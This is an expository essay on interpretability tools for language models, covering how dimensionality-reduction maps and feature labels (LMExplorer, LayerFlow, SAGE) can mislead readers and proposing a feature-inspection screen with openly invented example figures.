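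The review counts mismatches between methods and tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the papers reached false conclusions. It also leaves out the methods' settings because hardly any paper reported them, though they can change a map considerably. The figures may not hold in other fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar methods much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

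Interviews with 12 people who regularly make such maps suggest why the problem persists. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Four of the 12 did so without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticize another method. Choosing the map with the clearest groups is particularly risky with a method that can make faint groups look sharp, since the analyst may be picking the map that fits their expectations.

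Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers, meaning points unlike all the others. Jeon and colleagues consider both t-SNE and UMAP suitable, mainly because people found outliers well with them in an earlier user study. But Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from the rest, however unusual it is. On 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. Both findings could be right, since people can notice a dot that sits only slightly outside a cluster. Someone searching for unusual texts should still check the distances between the original embeddings.

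### Maps of every layer

Rita Sevastjanova, Mennatallah El-Assady and their collaborators have built several tools that compare a model's layers side by side. *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli et al., 2021) introduced LMExplorer, which stacks maps of BERT's 12 layers and draws a line from each word to itself in the next layer. Maps made separately can be rotated or flipped relative to each other, which would look like movement in the model, so the tool uses a version of UMAP that aligns each map with the previous one. Colours show how similar a word's activations are across sentences.

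The makers of LMExplorer used it to study 800 sentences from the news. They concluded that neither the number of meanings a word has nor the variety of its contexts fully explains how much its activations depend on context. This shows that specialists can use the tool to explore a question, but because these specialists built it, their demonstration is little evidence of what other readers would conclude.

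*LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022) relies more on scores than on the positions of dots on a plot. For each word, the tool finds the nearest neighbours other than the word itself and calculates, for example, how often they share its part of speech or have a similar spelling. In the upper layers of the six models studied, words such as "the" and "of" moved away from words with a similar grammatical function and toward words that carry the meaning of the sentence. On average, the embeddings of numbers depended little on context, but an average can hide a split like the one between percentages and sums of money in BERT.

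The researchers evaluated the scores by comparing them with earlier findings about BERT and working through case studies. Comparison with earlier work helps catch serious errors, but agreement is weaker evidence that a tool can reveal a distinction nobody expected, because the earlier findings came mostly from tests for human categories.

### Showing where the map is wrong

The most recent of these tools tries to warn readers about the map itself. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, add several layers of information to the linked maps:

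- outlines around the groups that a clustering program finds on the map, and around those it finds in the original embeddings
- a grid of the original distances between every pair of words
- lines that join each word to its true nearest neighbours, however far apart they are on the page
- colours that mark words with many false or missing neighbours on the map
- a label for each group, such as a part of speech or a phrase its members share, with a certainty score

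The certainty score is

certainty = (words in the group with the label / all words with the label)² × (words in the group with the label / words in the group)²

In the toy example, the group of percentages contains two of the four numbers and no other words. The label "number" is therefore true of the whole group but has a certainty of only (2/4)² × (2/2)² = 0.25, while "percentage" would score 1. From the low score, an analyst who thinks in parts of speech could see that "number" does not explain why these two words form their own group. However, LayerFlow can only offer labels from its built-in list of linguistic properties, so it might suggest the shared phrase "rate of", and the analyst would have to work out the rest.

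After a ten-minute introduction, a computational linguist tried the tool on three words with several meanings. For "post", the map of BERT's early layers showed distinct groups, but the original embeddings were so similar that the clustering program put nearly all of them in one cluster. The lines to the nearest neighbours often ran between groups on the map, which a plain map would not have shown.

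For "cell", the colours indicated a problem where biological cells, prison cells and political cells lay close together. The linguist decided that the map was right and the clustering program had wrongly merged the three senses, and a second map made with PCA supported this. The decision seems reasonable, but it shows that such warnings are hard to use. The clustering program behind them can be wrong, and a reader who expects to see word senses has a motive to dismiss a warning about a map that shows them.

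Three specialists in visual analysis also gave feedback on LayerFlow. They liked having several views and could not name a best one, but they found the quality measures among the hardest parts to interpret. The examples had at most 150 words per layer. Sevastjanova and colleagues did not compare people using LayerFlow with people using an ordinary map, so it is unknown whether the warnings prevent false conclusions. A good test would include maps with groups that the experimenters know are spurious.

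An earlier tool, *t-viSNE* (2020), was tested in a user study that its makers describe as promising. They left for later the question of how t-SNE can produce apparent clusters from random data. Mistaking such clusters for real ones is the error that a reader looking for a model's concepts most needs to avoid.

### Checking what readers have understood

Warnings help only if readers understand them. In their 2022 paper on rationalization, Sevastjanova and El-Assady recommend checking this with verification questions. For example, a designer might tell readers that a model represents 9.6 as a number, then ask whether the model expects the same next word after "at a rate of 9.6" and "a fine of $9.6". Readers who answer yes have wrongly taken "number" to be the whole explanation. The designer can answer this question by running the model. Questions about what an embedding means can't be answered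 this way, and could end up testing whether the reader agrees with the designer.

They also suggest building explanations from small units, so that the system can add detail or try another kind of explanation when a reader makes a mistake. The system needs a rule for when to stop. If it stops as soon as the reader is satisfied, it will favour persuasive explanations, including false ones. A safer rule would be to continue until the reader can predict what the model does with texts they have not seen.

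Another recommendation is to contrast top-down findings, which start from a human category, with bottom-up findings, which start from the model's own groupings. In the toy example, an analyst who saw the perfect part-of-speech score on the same screen as the clusters that split the numbers in two would at least have a reason to ask why the two results differ.

Sevastjanova and El-Assady also recommend group work, because people can learn from each other's mental models of language. But interviews by Jeon and colleagues suggest that groups can also spread mistakes. Five of the 12 practitioners they interviewed had colleagues who recommended t-SNE or UMAP, and two said they followed the advice of supervisors or senior colleagues without question. Asking people to write down their interpretations before the discussion would preserve some of the differences that make a group useful.

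All of this is advice from a position paper, and its authors left the user studies for later.

### Familiar words or new names?

Sevastjanova and El-Assady want explanations to use words and metaphors that readers already know, and to put statistical results into plain sentences. Without this, many readers could not begin to understand the explanations. But their account of rationalization implies that familiar words are risky, because readers fill gaps in an explanation with what they know about language, and they associate a great deal of that knowledge with terms from school grammar.

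Neuronpedia's label about negative contractions is easy to understand, but it wrongly leads readers to expect the feature to respond to "won't" and "don't". Hewitt and colleagues propose giving machine concepts new names, which would discourage this assumption. However, readers given only a new name would not know where to start interpreting the feature or where the familiar description fails.

A tool could give each feature a permanent neutral name, such as its number, and show a familiar label underneath as a current guess, next to texts where the label fails. The label gives readers a starting point, and it can change without anyone having to rename the feature. The list of failures probably matters more than the choice of name, because a plain English description such as "negative contractions, but not won't or don't" keeps readers from assuming that the feature covers all negative contractions.

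### Testing several labels at once

SAGE, the system by Han and colleagues that exposed the error about contractions, looks for such failures by having four copies of GPT-5 divide the work of proposing, testing and reviewing labels for a feature. They start from the ten texts that activate the feature most. After each test, the system can accept a label, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different text. Its instructions require at least one guess about what will not activate the feature.

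Neuronpedia described a feature in Gemma-2-2B as responding to mentions of locks and similar mechanisms that stop parts of a program from interfering with each other. SAGE confirmed that the feature was active on such code in several programming languages, then tested it on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed inactive, so the word "lock" alone was not enough to activate it. Another feature, in GPT-OSS-20B, had a label about land-based habitats and animals. SAGE found that it mainly detected the word "terrestrial", with weak activity on "aquatic" when the two words appeared in the same list. A reader who saw only the strongest examples could easily have thought the feature responded to the subject of land-based life rather than to the word.

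SAGE tests several labels for a feature in parallel, so it can keep more than one. It described a feature in Qwen3-4B as active on "amnesty" and on a second set of words including "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". People can understand this description but would have no reason to use it as a category.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's in four layers of each of three models. A new text counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best original example. The other measure is the simulation grade, the correlation between predicted and true activity on existing texts. These are averages over the four layers:

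| Model | New texts that succeed, Neuronpedia | New texts that succeed, SAGE | Correlation, Neuronpedia | Correlation, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE did better on new texts in all 12 layers. Its correlation was also higher in 11 layers and tied in one, but the gain was much smaller. Part of the larger gain on new texts may arise because that measure resembles the test SAGE uses to choose its labels. The measure also favours narrow labels. If a feature responds to both "amnesty" and "Armstrong", a label that mentions only "amnesty" will produce successful texts every time. Such omissions lower the correlation, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much more complete SAGE's labels are.

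Both measures are automatic and don't show what people would learn. Some of SAGE's labels are hard to read, with phrases such as "moderate activations with occasional spillover". Designers who want to use these results still have to decide how to present them.

### A screen for one feature

One way to do this is to show readers the evidence and let them compare two labels. Take the feature from the earlier example, which is active on 400 of 10,000 tokens and looks like a detector of percentages if one sees only the 20 strongest. The screen has a neutral heading, "Feature 1187", and begins with a table of everything in the collection, by strength of activation. The figures are invented:

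| Strength | Tokens | Percentages | Other decimals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 130 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Above 0, below 4 | 250 | 20 | 120 | 110 |
| Inactive | 9,600 | 25 | 20 | 9,555 |

The tool shows five random examples from each row below the table. The counts have to stay visible because the top row supplies a third of the active examples shown but contains only 5 percent of the activations.

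The screen then shows two labels with equal space. "Percentages" fits 100 of the 400 active tokens and covers 80 percent of all percentages in the collection. "Decimals" fits 280 of the 400, or 70 percent, and covers 280 of the 300 decimals in the collection, or 93 percent. Someone who saw only the first label would have no reason to notice that, in this example, the active percentages are all decimals and the 25 inactive ones are whole numbers.

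The near misses come next. These are short texts that differ in one respect at a time. The reader predicts which ones will activate the feature before seeing the activation strengths, so this part also serves as a verification question.

| Text | Expected if "percentages" is right | Expected if "decimals" is right | Strength at the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at a rate of 9.6" | active | active | 9 |
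| "at a rate of 10" | active | inactive | 0 |
| "a plank of length 9.6" | inactive | active | 5 |
| "a plank of length 10" | inactive | inactive | 0 |

The first and last texts don't help the reader choose between the two labels, but the middle two support "decimals". That label still doesn't explain why the same number has a strength of 9 in one context and 5 in another, so the reader might write a third label, "decimals, most strongly in percentages", and test it on new texts of their own.

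The last part of the screen lists the 120 active tokens (30 percent) that neither label covers and shows a random sample of them. Most are weak, so they may be noise, but they could also contain a second pattern like the one SAGE found alongside "amnesty". This part should be headed "Unexplained", because a vague category such as "other numbers and symbols" would make the explanation look complete.

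This screen takes longer to read than a one-line label, and the weak examples may confuse people more than they help. Researchers could test this by showing one group the full screen and another group only the label and the 20 strongest examples, then asking both to predict the feature's activity on randomly selected new texts. They should include some features from a randomised autoencoder, to see whether the screen also makes people less willing to find meaning where the model has learned none.
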